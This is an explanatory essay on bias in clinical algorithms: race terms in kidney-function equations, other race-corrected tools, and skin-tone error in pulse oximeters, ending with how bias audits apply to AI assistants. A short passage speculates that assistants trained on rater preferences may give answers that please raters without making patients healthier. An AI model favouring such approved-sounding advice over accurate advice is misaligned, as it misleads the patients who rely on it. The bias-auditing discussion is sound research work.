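# Race-corrected clinical algorithms and the auditing of bias in AI advice

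## Three ways a patient's group can affect a clinical tool

A clinical algorithm is a rule or calculation that turns facts about a patient into a result that guides care. Some have given different results to patients of different races because their designers included race in the formula. Others have worked less well for one group than another even though they don't use race. Doctors and statisticians have argued about these effects for years, especially in equations that estimate kidney function and devices that measure blood oxygen through the skin. Researchers now look for similar effects in advice from AI systems.

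### From a number to a decision

*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) counts everything from simple flowcharts to AI models as clinical algorithms. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations and regulators, defines algorithms more broadly, including any quantitative information that reaches a decision-maker to inform a decision. By that definition, a score for the risk of dying in intensive care is an algorithm, and so is the reading on a fingertip oxygen sensor, since the sensor detects only light and a calculation converts it into an oxygen level. The broader definition is useful because it covers tools that their users may never have thought of as algorithms.

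A tool's result affects a patient's care through decision thresholds, the cut-offs at which staff change what they do next. The estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, is a calculated measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface. A low value means poor filtering. Suppose a clinic refers patients for transplant assessment once their eGFR falls to 20. A patient with a result of 18 qualifies, but raising that result by 16 percent, to 20.9, would make the patient wait. The same percentage increase would move a healthy person from 90 to 104 without changing their care, because no cut-off lies between the two values. The importance of a group effect therefore depends on both its size and where the thresholds lie.

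Some thresholds depend on rank. In the care programmes that Obermeyer and colleagues describe, patients with the top few percent of risk scores automatically enter a scheme that offers extra help, so each patient's place depends on the other patients' scores. A patient's group can also change the threshold without changing the number compared with it. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a brief from the US health policy research organisation KFF, gives the example of diabetes testing, where guidance sets a different body mass index cut-off for Asian and Pacific Islander patients without symptoms.

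### A written correction, a missing correction and a badly chosen target

A race correction is a term in a clinical formula that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. For years, kidney equations raised the eGFR of patients recorded as Black, by about 16 percent in the version that Horsfall and colleagues cite. In use, someone ticks a box and the result goes up, as reflected in the headline of The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025), which continues "Check this box for yes". KFF lists other written corrections, including those in lung function tests and in a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean.

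A missing correction is harder to see. A pulse oximeter, a clip-on device that estimates blood oxygen from light passed through the skin, can miss low oxygen in patients with dark skin, probably because its makers calibrated it mostly on people with light skin. Its formula contains no race term, but it also leaves out skin pigment, which affects the measurement because the light has to pass through it.

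Such errors do not always disadvantage the same group. KFF describes skin meters for newborn jaundice that underestimate the risk in babies with lighter skin and overestimate it in babies with darker skin. Underestimating the risk can delay treatment of a dangerous condition, and overestimating it leads to needless blood tests. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians who use AI, points out that the oximeter's error also has implications for every AI model that takes oxygen saturation as an input.

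A tool can predict its target accurately and still be biased if the target is badly chosen. Hospitals and insurers wanted to find patients who would soon be very ill, but the software they bought predicted who would cost the most. It therefore understated the needs of Black patients, who tend to receive less care for the same illness. Obermeyer and colleagues call what a tool should predict its ideal target and what it does predict its actual target. Bias caused by a gap between the two is "label choice bias", since "label" is the machine-learning term for the variable a model learns to predict. They report meeting this fault far more often than a failure to predict the right target accurately, though this is an impression from their work with dozens of organisations, not a count of all algorithms in use. The same bias could plausibly arise well outside medicine. Lenders have no direct measure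 of creditworthiness and use income instead, and police data record arrests, which are an imperfect guide to crimes.

This section separates the three cases because each requires a different check. Anyone with the formula can find a written correction by reading it. Reading the formula won't reveal a missing correction, which shows only when someone compares the tool's output with a reference measurement, meaning a more trustworthy measurement of the same thing. A badly chosen target can pass even that check if the auditor picks the wrong reference. The cost software predicted cost accurately for Black and White patients alike, so a test of that accuracy would have found no problem. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that no routine check will expose a bad target, and that a person has to specify what the tool ought to predict and judge it against that.

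Real tools do not always fit under one heading. Horsfall and colleagues note that a model with no race input can still reproduce racial disparities through other variables, such as a patient's insurance status or pattern of other illnesses. They also warn that deleting a race term may make an algorithm less fair, depending on what the algorithm is for. If the term compensated for a real difference in how well a formula fits two groups, the formula would go from having a written correction to missing one it needs. Much of the dispute over the kidney equations is about whether their race term compensated for such a difference.

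### Race, ancestry and skin tone

A patient's "group" can mean their race, ethnicity or ancestry, which clinical tools have often conflated. *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025), a report by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, defines race as a "sociopolitical construct conceived to describe and categorize people hierarchically". It uses ethnicity to refer to a shared national or regional background with common cultural and historical experience. Ancestry is a person's descent or lineage.

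Changes in the official categories show that race is a social classification. The list of races on the US census has changed nearly every decade since 1790. In the early twentieth century, Americans commonly regarded Italian, Irish and Jewish people as separate races. The federal government set a standard list of four races in 1977 and expanded it to five in 1997. The 1997 directive, which the National Academies quote, states that the categories "are not anthropologically or scientifically based". In 2024 the government merged race and ethnicity into one question with seven categories, including a new one for Middle Eastern or North African people. A patient's recorded race can thus change with the form, without any change in the patient's kidneys. The record may also be wrong. KFF reports substantial misclassification of race in electronic health records, with the largest discrepancies among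 people who identify as Hispanic.

Ancestry overlaps only loosely with race. Human genetic variation is continuous across populations, and large studies have found more of it within racial groups than between them. Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, is more common at birth among Black Americans, and American medicine long regarded it as a Black disease. The National Academies explain that the distribution of the sickle cell trait follows the burden of malaria, so the disease is not equally common across Africa, and people from Greece, India and Turkey have it too. A doctor who treats race and ancestry as the same thing may fail to test patients from those countries.

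The National Academies acknowledge that there is no consensus on whether race is biologically meaningless or whether doctors should use it in medical decisions. Some researchers and physicians hold that race tracks geographic ancestry well enough to be an imperfect proxy when nothing better is available. Critics answer that such a rough proxy will be wrong for many individuals, and that using it perpetuates the belief that races are biological kinds.

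Skin tone is a physical property that varies widely among people who share a racial label. Medicine has measured it poorly. The most common scale in dermatology, the Fitzpatrick skin type, originally described how easily skin burns in ultraviolet light. According to KFF, many clinicians misuse it to describe skin colour as a proxy for race.

The kidney equation used a race label from the patient's record. The oximeter's light passes through skin pigment regardless of what the record says, so comparing Black and White patients reveals the fault only indirectly, and a study that measured skin tone would show it better. The cost software reflected how the health system had treated people, so race as a social category is close to the right thing to compare. The National Academies advise researchers to match the measure to its purpose. An auditor who groups patients by whatever the database contains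 can underestimate an effect or attribute it to the wrong cause.

### What an AI assistant can pick up about its user

An AI assistant answers questions and gives advice in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings that are produced by training rather than written by a programmer. An auditor can find a race correction in a kidney formula by reading the formula, but would find no line in the model that multiplies a result by a factor for Black patients.

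The assistant may still respond to a user's group, which users sometimes state outright and also reveal indirectly. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested four kinds of demographic cue, meaning anything that signals the user's group to the model: a first name in a short note of the kind that assistants store about their users, questions reworded from Standard American English into African American Vernacular English, earlier conversations, and an explicit label such as "Black male". The four cues led to different conclusions about bias, so an assistant that looks even-handed when users have different names may look less so when they have different labels.

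Cues to a user's group can be subtler than a name. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses matched conversations about 50 scenarios, each conversation with five exchanges. The cued and neutral versions covered the same topics and differed only in one small detail per user message, about food, hobbies or cultural references. Neither version stated the user's race, gender or age, but the researchers also wrote versions that stated the group outright, for comparison. Such experiments look for cases where a model deduces a user's background from the prompt and adjusts its answer. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a study of how ChatGPT's answers vary with a user's apparent politics, calls this implicit personalization.

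Stored history gives a patient's group more ways to affect an assistant's advice, because a remark in one conversation can affect medical advice in another. *Tailored to you* (2026) personalised an assistant by adding summaries of earlier conversations, or a description of the user drawn from a survey, to the standing instructions that the model receives before each chat. The model was told not to speculate about the user beyond what it had received, so the experiment does not measure the effect of inferred traits.

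A model may not act on a cue that is available to it. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) examined models that take speech as input and found that they made limited use of vocal cues to the speaker's age or gender. Their answers mostly reflected the tendencies of the underlying text model. Stating the speaker's gender explicitly increased personalisation sharply. The tests did not concern medical advice, but they show why an auditor has to measure the effect of each cue rather than assume it.

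Each of the three clinical cases has a possible counterpart in an AI assistant. Medical writing from past decades contains race corrections, and a model trained on it may repeat them. A model may also interpret some dialects less accurately and give their speakers worse answers, much as an oximeter performs worse on skin tones its makers seldom tested. Finally, developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, and the answer a rater prefers may not be the one that would make a patient healthier. These are hypotheses, and only tests can show how often such problems occur.

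### What a bias audit has to establish

A bias audit is a planned check of whether a tool's results or errors differ between groups, and whether good evidence supports any difference it finds. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* defines algorithmic bias as differing results or performance that may lead to differing allocation or outcomes between subgroups. Obermeyer and colleagues propose a test based on need, in which two people with the same score should have the same basic needs, whatever their race. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. For example, an assistant that warns a woman, but not a man, that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy gives different results to two groups. This difference is warranted, meaning that good evidence supports it, and it counts as bias only if the auditor treats every difference as a fault.

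Auditors also disagree about how much of a tool they need to see. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, an article by members of the team that studied the cost software, argues that regulators don't need to know how a tool works. They can compare its scores with data on the outcome that matters, group by group, and this will reveal a bias whether it comes from a race term, unrepresentative data or a bad target. The argument is strong where such outcome data exist, but weaker for an assistant's advice about back pain or a new medicine, because the answer is prose and often no one records what happened to the person who asked.

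Reading formulas to find race corrections works only if somebody knows the formulas are there, so a correction that anyone could read may survive for years because no one has looked for it. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. But a brief that the Digital Medicine Society, a non-profit, wrote for the California Health Care Foundation (CHCF) found a "long tail" of lesser-known ones still in use in the state's record systems, laboratory reference ranges and vendor software, with no consistent inventory.

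An auditor can read a tool's formula, compare its output with a reference measurement, or change the group of an imagined patient and see whether the advice changes. We can use both the history of the clinical tools and the newer studies of AI assistants to ask which of these tests detects a written correction, which detects a missing one, and which detects a badly chosen target.

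## What reading the equations revealed

Medical journals had printed the kidney equations with the term for Black patients written out, so reading them required no special access. Finding out where the number in that term came from took more work, because it meant going back to the studies behind each equation to see who had taken part, who had recorded the participants' race and why the researchers thought race belonged in the formula.

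### Why creatinine is only a rough guide

Laboratories usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that forms when muscle breaks down creatine, its store of quick energy. The kidneys filter creatinine out of the blood, so its level rises when they filter less. While the level is steady, the kidneys remove creatinine as fast as the body makes it, which gives a simple relation:

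$$\text{filtration rate} \approx \frac{\text{creatinine made per minute}}{\text{creatinine concentration in the blood}}$$

A blood test measures only the concentration of creatinine. Suppose two people have kidneys that filter equally well, but one person makes 20 percent more creatinine. That person's blood level will be 20 percent higher, and a formula that assumes everyone makes the same amount will underestimate their filtration by about 17 percent.

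Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023) explain in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* that the kidney's tubules also secrete some creatinine into the urine. The antibiotic trimethoprim reduces that secretion, which raises blood creatinine without changing filtration. Diet, pregnancy and obesity also affect the level. Doctors can measure filtration directly by giving the patient a marker substance such as iothalamate and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it. This is costly and laborious, so most patients get an estimate instead.

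Age and sex went into the formulas mainly as stand-ins for how much creatinine a person makes. The evidence for such terms was sometimes weak. The Cockcroft–Gault equation of 1976, which doctors still use for dosing cancer drugs, had no race term and was based on data from 249 hospitalised Canadian men. Cockcroft and Gault had no data of their own on women, but suggested multiplying the result by 0.85 for them based on earlier work.

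### How regression produced the multipliers

The race term first appeared in the MDRD equation, named after the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease trial, which tested low-protein diets and strict blood pressure control. *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999) used data from the trial's 1,628 patients, all with chronic kidney disease, whose filtration rate the researchers had measured with iothalamate. They derived candidate formulas from a random 1,070 of the patients, compared them on the other 558, and then recalculated the coefficients using all the patients.

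The method was linear regression on logarithms. In the four-variable form that most laboratories later adopted, it looks like this:

$$\ln(\text{GFR}) = a + b\,\ln(\text{creatinine}) + c\,\ln(\text{age}) + d\,(\text{female}) + \beta\,(\text{Black})$$

The last two variables are 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. Fitting the model means choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors. β is then the average difference in log GFR between Black patients and other patients of the same creatinine level, age and sex. Undoing the logarithm turns an added term into a multiplier, so a β of about 0.19 becomes a factor of 1.21.

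That factor depends on what else is in the equation. *Using Standardized Serum Creatinine Values in the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease Study Equation* (Levey, Coresh and colleagues, 2006) gives both versions. The original six-variable equation also used blood urea and albumin, and its multiplier for Black patients was 1.18. Without those two measurements, the multiplier rose to about 1.21, or 1.212 in the recalibrated version on the National Kidney Foundation's *MDRD Study Equation* page. The 21 percent is the part of the average gap that the other variables left unexplained, and nobody had measured it in any particular person.

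The race coefficient in the MDRD equation for kidney function rested on 197 Black patients, 12 percent of the sample. According to Levey and colleagues, study staff assigned ethnicity "without explicit criteria, probably by examination of skin color". Mohottige and colleagues add that the analysis counted 87 Hispanic patients, 17 Asian patients and 23 recorded as "other" as White.

In 2009, a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants and arrived at a multiplier of 1.159. In the pooled data, Black participants' measured filtration was on average 15.9 percent higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. The sample included 2,601 Black people, up from 197, but they were not a cross-section of Black Americans. By Mohottige and colleagues' count, 1,807 of them came from a single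 study of Black patients with high blood pressure and reduced kidney function. That study had no patients with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease, and nearly half of its participants had incomes below $15,000 a year.

The comparison group differed in other ways. The participant table in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) shows that 17 percent of the non-Black participants in the 2009 data were prospective kidney donors, who are healthy by selection, against under 3 percent of the Black participants. It also shows that 37 percent of the non-Black participants had diabetes, against 11 percent of the Black participants. The regression had no term for which study a person came from, so some of the 15.9 percent could reflect whom each study recruited. The developers tried adding diabetes, weight and transplant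 status, but the estimates barely improved. Recruitment is therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, though this result doesn't show how much of the gap recruitment does explain.

### The muscle-mass explanation

The 1999 paper explained the difference by stating that "black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons" on average. More muscle would mean more creatinine, so the claim, if true, could explain the difference. But the researchers hadn't measured their participants' muscle mass, as Brigham and Women's Hospital's *How Bias Persists* points out. They relied on three earlier studies.

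Those studies provided weak support. In AJMC's *Flawed Racial Assumptions in eGFR Have Care Implications*, the kidney specialist Nwamaka Eneanya describes them as small, poor-quality studies published from the 1970s to the 1990s. One examined the body composition of about 240 Black and White children. Mohottige and colleagues find that the cited work relied on convenience samples (people who were easy to recruit) and lacked validated tools for assessing muscle. The 2009 equation's developers kept the explanation, and the Academy of Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine notes that they cited no new support for it.

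Later research has made it less likely that muscle is the full explanation. The Academy summarises studies in which the association with Black race persisted after adjustment for height, body mass index and bioelectrical impedance, which estimates body composition using a weak electric current. The association tracked the proportion of a person's African ancestry best. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene are associated with elevated serum creatinine levels* offers a possible mechanism. GATM carries the instructions for an enzyme the body uses to make creatine, so a variant could raise creatinine in someone with ordinary muscles and healthy kidneys.

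Black participants in these studies did have higher creatinine at the same measured filtration, although the explanation given for the difference was poor. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* bases its argument for keeping the race term on that difference. The critics' best reply is that even if inherited variants account for part of the gap, a tick-box for race is a poor way to find the people who carry them. Mohottige and colleagues also ask what "Black" meant when the 2009 equation's test data included people recruited in France, where the label has a different social history.

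### One patient, three results

The 2009 CKD-EPI creatinine equation, with S for creatinine in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), is:

$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \min\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.018\ (\text{if female}) \times 1.159\ (\text{if Black})$$

Here κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The terms "min" and "max" pick the smaller and larger of two numbers, which gives the equation a gentle slope when creatinine is below κ and a steep one above it. The review *Kidney function estimation equations* explains that the developers changed the slope this way because MDRD had underestimated filtration in healthy people.

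In 2021 Inker and colleagues went back to the same 8,254 participants and fitted the same kind of equation without telling the regression anyone's race. The result, which *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* sets out, is:

$$\text{eGFR} = 142 \times \min\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}} \times 1.012\ (\text{if female})$$

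κ is unchanged, and α is now −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men.

If a 50-year-old man has a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL, that is four times κ, so the "min" term equals 1 and drops out. The 2009 equation without its race term gives 141 × 4^(−1.209) × 0.993^50, which is about 18.6. If he is recorded as Black, the race multiplier raises this to 21.5. The 2021 equation gives 19.7 regardless of his recorded race.

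In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can begin to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant at a GFR of 20 or below. Researchers at the University of Washington note in a Physician's Weekly report that this GFR usually comes from an equation. With the same blood sample, this man could therefore join the list as a White patient but not as a Black one. Under the 2009 equation, a White man of 50 qualified once his creatinine reached about 3.39 mg/dL, while a Black man of the same age did not qualify until his kidney function had worsened enough to raise his creatinine to about 3.83. Under the 2021 equation, both qualify at about 3.56.

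Reading coefficients one at a time can mislead. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) remark in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a widely discussed article on race correction, that the 2009 equation's race term of 1.159 is larger than its sex term of 1.018. This is true of the two printed multipliers, but sex also enters through κ. A woman of 50 with the same creatinine of 3.6 would get about 14.0, a quarter less than the man's 18.6, even though her multiplier is above 1. A reader has to run the whole formula with and without a characteristic to see how much it matters.

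### A catalogue of thirteen tools

Vyas and colleagues extended others' work on the kidney equations to medicine in general. They listed 13 tools in eight specialties whose results changed with the patient's race or ethnicity, and called the list partial. The table gives seven of them.

| Tool | What it estimates | How race enters |
|---|---|---|
| American Heart Association heart failure score | Death in hospital | Adds 3 points for patients who are not Black |
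| Society of Thoracic Surgeons calculator | Death and complications after heart surgery | Raises a low-risk bypass patient's risk of death from 0.492% to 0.586% if the patient is Black |
| Kidney Donor Risk Index | Failure of a donated kidney | Raises the risk if the donor is African American |
| STONE score | Kidney stones in patients with flank pain | Gives 3 of 13 points for not being Black |
| Urinary infection calculator | Infection in children aged 2 to 23 months | Puts the risk about 2.5 times higher if the child is not Black |
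| FRAX, US version | Fracture within ten years | Multiplies a woman's risk by 0.43 if she is Black, 0.50 if Asian, 0.53 if Hispanic |
| Rectal cancer calculator | Survival after diagnosis | Gives Black patients coefficients of 1.18 to 1.72, against 1 for White patients |

The race terms lower Black patients' estimated risk of heart failure death and fractures but raise their estimated risk from heart surgery. Vyas and colleagues argue that either change can disadvantage them. A low heart failure score may mean less attention from specialists, and a high surgical risk score may steer a patient away from an operation that would help.

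The equations often came with no explanation for including race. The heart association gave no rationale for its three points, and the developers of the donor index and the STONE score didn't suggest why race should matter. The thoracic surgeons said they didn't know the mechanism and included race because it was associated with outcomes. Vyas and colleagues call this a "defensible empirical logic", since minority patients do often have different outcomes and a regression will pick that up. But they object to turning a correlation in a dataset into an instruction for treating the next patient. If Black patients have fared worse because of poor care or the strain of living with racism, a formula that treats the difference as biological may lead doctors to accept the worse outcomes.

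The racial categories are also hard to apply to patients who fit more than one. Vyas and colleagues raise two questions that the guidelines did not address: whether a doctor should apply two corrections to a pregnant woman from the Dominican Republic who identifies as both Black and Hispanic, and how to calculate eGFR for someone with a White mother and a Black father.

Two entries in the catalogue work differently from the kidney equations. One is spirometry, a lung function test in which the patient blows into a machine and software compares the result with the value predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. American spirometers lowered the predicted value by 10 to 15 percent for people labelled Black and 4 to 6 percent for people labelled Asian, and left the measurement unchanged. If a man blows 3.0 litres and his predicted value is 4.0, he is at 75 percent of normal.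 Lowering the prediction by 15 percent, to 3.4 litres, puts him at 88 percent, so his lungs look healthier. A doctor who sees only the percentage can't tell that race affected it.

The other is the calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean, which doctors used to advise women deciding whether to attempt labour after one caesarean. Its logistic regression equation subtracted 0.671 for Black women and 0.680 for Hispanic women, and added 0.888 for a previous vaginal birth. These coefficients act on the odds, so the subtraction for Black women lowers a 70 percent chance of success to about 54 percent. The original study had found that marital status and type of insurance were also associated with success, but the calculator's developers left both out and kept race. Only someone who went back to that study would have noticed the omission. The choice is hard to defend on biological grounds, because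 insurance doesn't change a woman's pelvis, and its association with success suggests that social circumstances were affecting the outcome.

### What the formula doesn't show

Vyas and colleagues end with three questions for any race correction: whether the evidence for it is robust, whether there is a plausible causal mechanism, and whether using it would relieve or worsen health inequities. Reading the formula and its source studies does much to answer the first two. It revealed that staff had judged the race of the 197 patients by eye, and that nobody had checked the claim about muscle mass.

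Reading the equations reveals much less about whether the race terms harmed patients. In the catalogue's column on equity, all 13 entries are hedged with "may", "might", "could" or "potentially". The hedging is appropriate because the harms are inferred from the direction of each term, without outcome data for most of them. For the kidney equations, removing the race term could also either help or harm a patient. Inker and colleagues point out that a lower eGFR can bring earlier diagnosis and treatment, but can also rule out therapies that are unsafe when filtration is low. A Black patient whose eGFR falls when the term is removed may start accruing waiting time for a transplant sooner, but may also become ineligible for a drug.

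A reader also can't tell from an equation whether a term improves the estimate. The STONE score lists points for race just as it lists points for blood in the urine, and only a separate study with new patients showed that race didn't predict kidney stones. Printed coefficients also look more settled than they are. *Study variation in estimating Glomerular Filtration Rate (GFR) from serum creatinine* gives the 2021 equation's exponent for higher creatinine as −1.200, with a narrow confidence interval of −1.211 to −1.189. Yet several of the individual studies it lists have exponents between about −0.4 and −0.7, a much flatter slope. The sex multiplier is 1.012 in the equation, but it is above 1 in some of those studies and below 1 in others.

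The 2021 equation contains no race term, yet the racial make-up of its source data affects every result. Black participants made up 31.5 percent of that data. When Inker and colleagues recalculated the equation with that share set at different values from 0 to 100 percent, the error in each group changed but the gap between the groups stayed the same. The 50-year-old man's result would have been closer to 18.6 with no Black participants and closer to 21.5 with only Black participants. As published, the equation tends to put Black patients' filtration slightly too low and other patients' slightly too high, which an auditor could not learn from reading the formula. To find out which of the three results is closest to the truth for this man, someone would have to give him iothalamate and measure how fast his kidneys clear it.

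## What comparison with a reference measurement revealed

The reference measurement for blood oxygen is quicker than the one for kidney function. A laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter analyses blood drawn from an artery and measures what share of the haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, has oxygen bound to it. This share is called the arterial oxygen saturation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, treats it as the gold standard and the pulse oximeter's reading as an estimate of it.

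Most patients never have their oximeter reading compared with an arterial blood test, because puncturing an artery hurts and the test captures only one moment. Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, cite an emergency department study in which only 1.1 percent of patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, had an arterial test. An oximeter could therefore read too high for years without anyone on the ward noticing.

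### From two colours of light to a percentage

A pulse oximeter shines red light (a wavelength of about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (often about 940) into a fingertip and measures how much of each comes through. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen. For infrared light the difference is smaller and reversed, so comparing the two measurements helps estimate oxygen saturation.

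Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb light too. To single out the arteries, the device uses the pulse. Each heartbeat pushes a little more arterial blood into the finger, and the transmitted light dips. The device divides this dip by the average transmitted light for each colour, then divides the red result by the infrared one. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, write the ratio as:

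$$R = \frac{\Delta T_{\text{red}} / \bar{T}_{\text{red}}}{\Delta T_{\text{infrared}} / \bar{T}_{\text{infrared}}}$$

Here ΔT is the change in transmitted light over a pulse and T̄ is the average. A second formula, the calibration curve, turns R into the percentage on the screen:

$$\text{reading} = C_1 - C_2 \times R$$

To find the constants C₁ and C₂, manufacturers have healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers record R and measure oxygen saturation in samples of arterial blood. The line that best fits these pairs of values gives the constants. With illustrative constants of 110 and 25, an R of 0.60 gives a reading of 95 percent and an R of 0.88 gives 88 percent.

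The divisions remove the effect of skin pigment only if melanin, the main pigment, blocks the same share of every wavelength in the red beam. If it blocked half the light at each wavelength, the dip and the average would both halve and R would stay the same. But oximeters use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which emit a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. More melanin therefore shifts the beam's average wavelength towards the long end, where oxygen makes less difference to how much red light haemoglobin absorbs. R falls, and because the formula subtracts R, the reading rises. In the example above, a drop in R from 0.88 to 0.82 would make the screen show 89.5 percent for a patient whose true saturation is 88 percent.

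Blaney and Fantini (2026), in *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, tested this explanation in a simulation. With LEDs whose light spanned 50 nanometres, the upper end of what they expect in real oximeters, the calibration curve changed with the amount of melanin. The error grew as melanin increased and as true saturation fell. With lasers, which they modelled as emitting a single wavelength, the curve did not depend on melanin. Another group's earlier simulation produced a similar bias without modelling the spread of wavelengths, so that spread may be one of several causes that add up.

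Putcha and colleagues also studied live Hampshire pigs, which have both pigmented and unpigmented skin. The red signal responded less to changes in oxygen under pigmented skin. Differences in health between animals can't explain this, because both kinds of skin lie over the same animal's blood.

The error affects different patients depending on who took part in the calibration. Benner and colleagues say that about 85 percent of participants usually have light skin, so the curve fits light skin and gives readings that are too high on dark skin. They point out that calibrating mostly on dark-skinned volunteers would reverse the problem and cause false alarms in light-skinned patients. The make-up of the source data matters here, as it did for the 2021 kidney equation. Benner and colleagues propose replacing the LEDs with lasers, which manufacturers would have to keep from overheating the skin.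 Blaney and Fantini also favour lasers but caution that the signal through dark skin could still be weaker.

### Sjoding's hospital records

Reports that oximeters read too high on dark skin go back about four decades. They got wide attention only in December 2020, when Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues published a short letter, *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, in the New England Journal of Medicine. The researchers used existing hospital records to match oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. One set of records had 10,789 pairs from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The other had 37,308 pairs from 7,342 White and 1,050 Black patients in intensive care at 178 hospitals.

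They then counted cases of hidden low oxygen, in which a pulse oximeter gives an acceptable reading even though the patient's blood oxygen is low. In the letter, this meant an arterial saturation below 88 percent with an oximeter reading of 92 to 96 percent. At Michigan, it occurred in 11.7 percent of oximeter readings in that range from Black patients and 3.6 percent of those from White patients. In the 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 percent. These are percentages of measurements, so one very ill person could contribute several.

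*The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case that uses the Michigan figures, explains that hospitals admit patients who newly need oxygen, so a doctor who sees a reading of 92 percent may send a Black patient home when the true value is much lower.

The average error behind these figures is small. Benner and colleagues took pooled results from recent studies, in which oximeters read 1.16 percentage points too high on average for Black patients and 0.44 too high for White patients. The scatter around the average, measured as a standard deviation, was 4.48 points for Black patients and 3.80 for White patients. Suppose the screen shows 94 percent. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that true saturation is below 88 is:

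$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{94 - 88 - \text{average error}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)$$

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The formula gives 14 percent for Black patients and 7 percent for White patients. A difference of less than one point in the average, together with somewhat more scatter, doubles the risk. The average and the scatter each account for roughly half of the increase, so a manufacturer who corrected only the average would leave much of the gap.

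Sjoding and colleagues' percentages measure how likely a patient with a given reading is to have low oxygen, which is what a nurse needs to know. But that likelihood also depends on how common low oxygen is in each group. A device might miss 10 percent of low-oxygen cases in every group. If 100 of 1,000 patients in one group have low oxygen and 50 of 1,000 in another, the device will miss ten people in the first group and five in the second. Hidden low oxygen will be twice as common in the first group even though the device works equally well on both. To rule this out, researchers have to compare readings across skin tones among patients with the same true saturation.

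Studies of other hospitals found an effect in the same direction. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, which covers US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2019, also offers evidence on whether clinicians can take one arterial sample, check that the oximeter agrees with it, and trust the oximeter from then on. A recent match between the two gave some reassurance about later normal oximeter readings in White patients, but less in Black patients.

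How much harm the errors have done is less clear. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions. Patients with hidden low oxygen fairly consistently do worse than other patients. But most studies estimated how common the problem was separately from patients' outcomes, and few tested whether the device's error caused the difference in outcomes.

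### Measuring the skin as well as the blood

Sjoding and colleagues had to rely on the race in the patient's record, but in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026), Martin, Doidge and colleagues measured skin tone directly. They studied five models of fingertip oximeter that England's National Health Service had given to people with covid-19 to use at home. The participants were 903 patients on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, and the researchers deliberately recruited more people with darker skin than a random sample would contain. Staff put the oximeters on a patient's fingers, waited for the readings to settle, wrote them down and immediately took arterial blood. This produced 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood oxygen readings.

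The researchers recorded the colour of the back of each patient's hand with a handheld spectrophotometer, which measures reflected light. They used the readings to calculate the individual typology angle, which is higher for lighter skin. The typical light-skinned patient had an angle of 46 degrees, and the typical dark-skinned patient had an angle of −44 degrees.

At the same true saturation, all five models read higher on dark skin than on light skin, by an average of 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points. The effect on decisions was much larger. The health service had told home users to seek medical help at a reading of 94 or below, so the researchers counted how often a device showed more than 94 when true saturation was 92 or less. Depending on the model, this happened in 1.2 to 26.9 percent of cases for light skin and 7.6 to 62.2 percent for dark skin. Within each model, the rate was 2.3 to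 7.1 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. The analysis adjusted for true saturation, so a difference in how ill the groups were can't easily explain the result.

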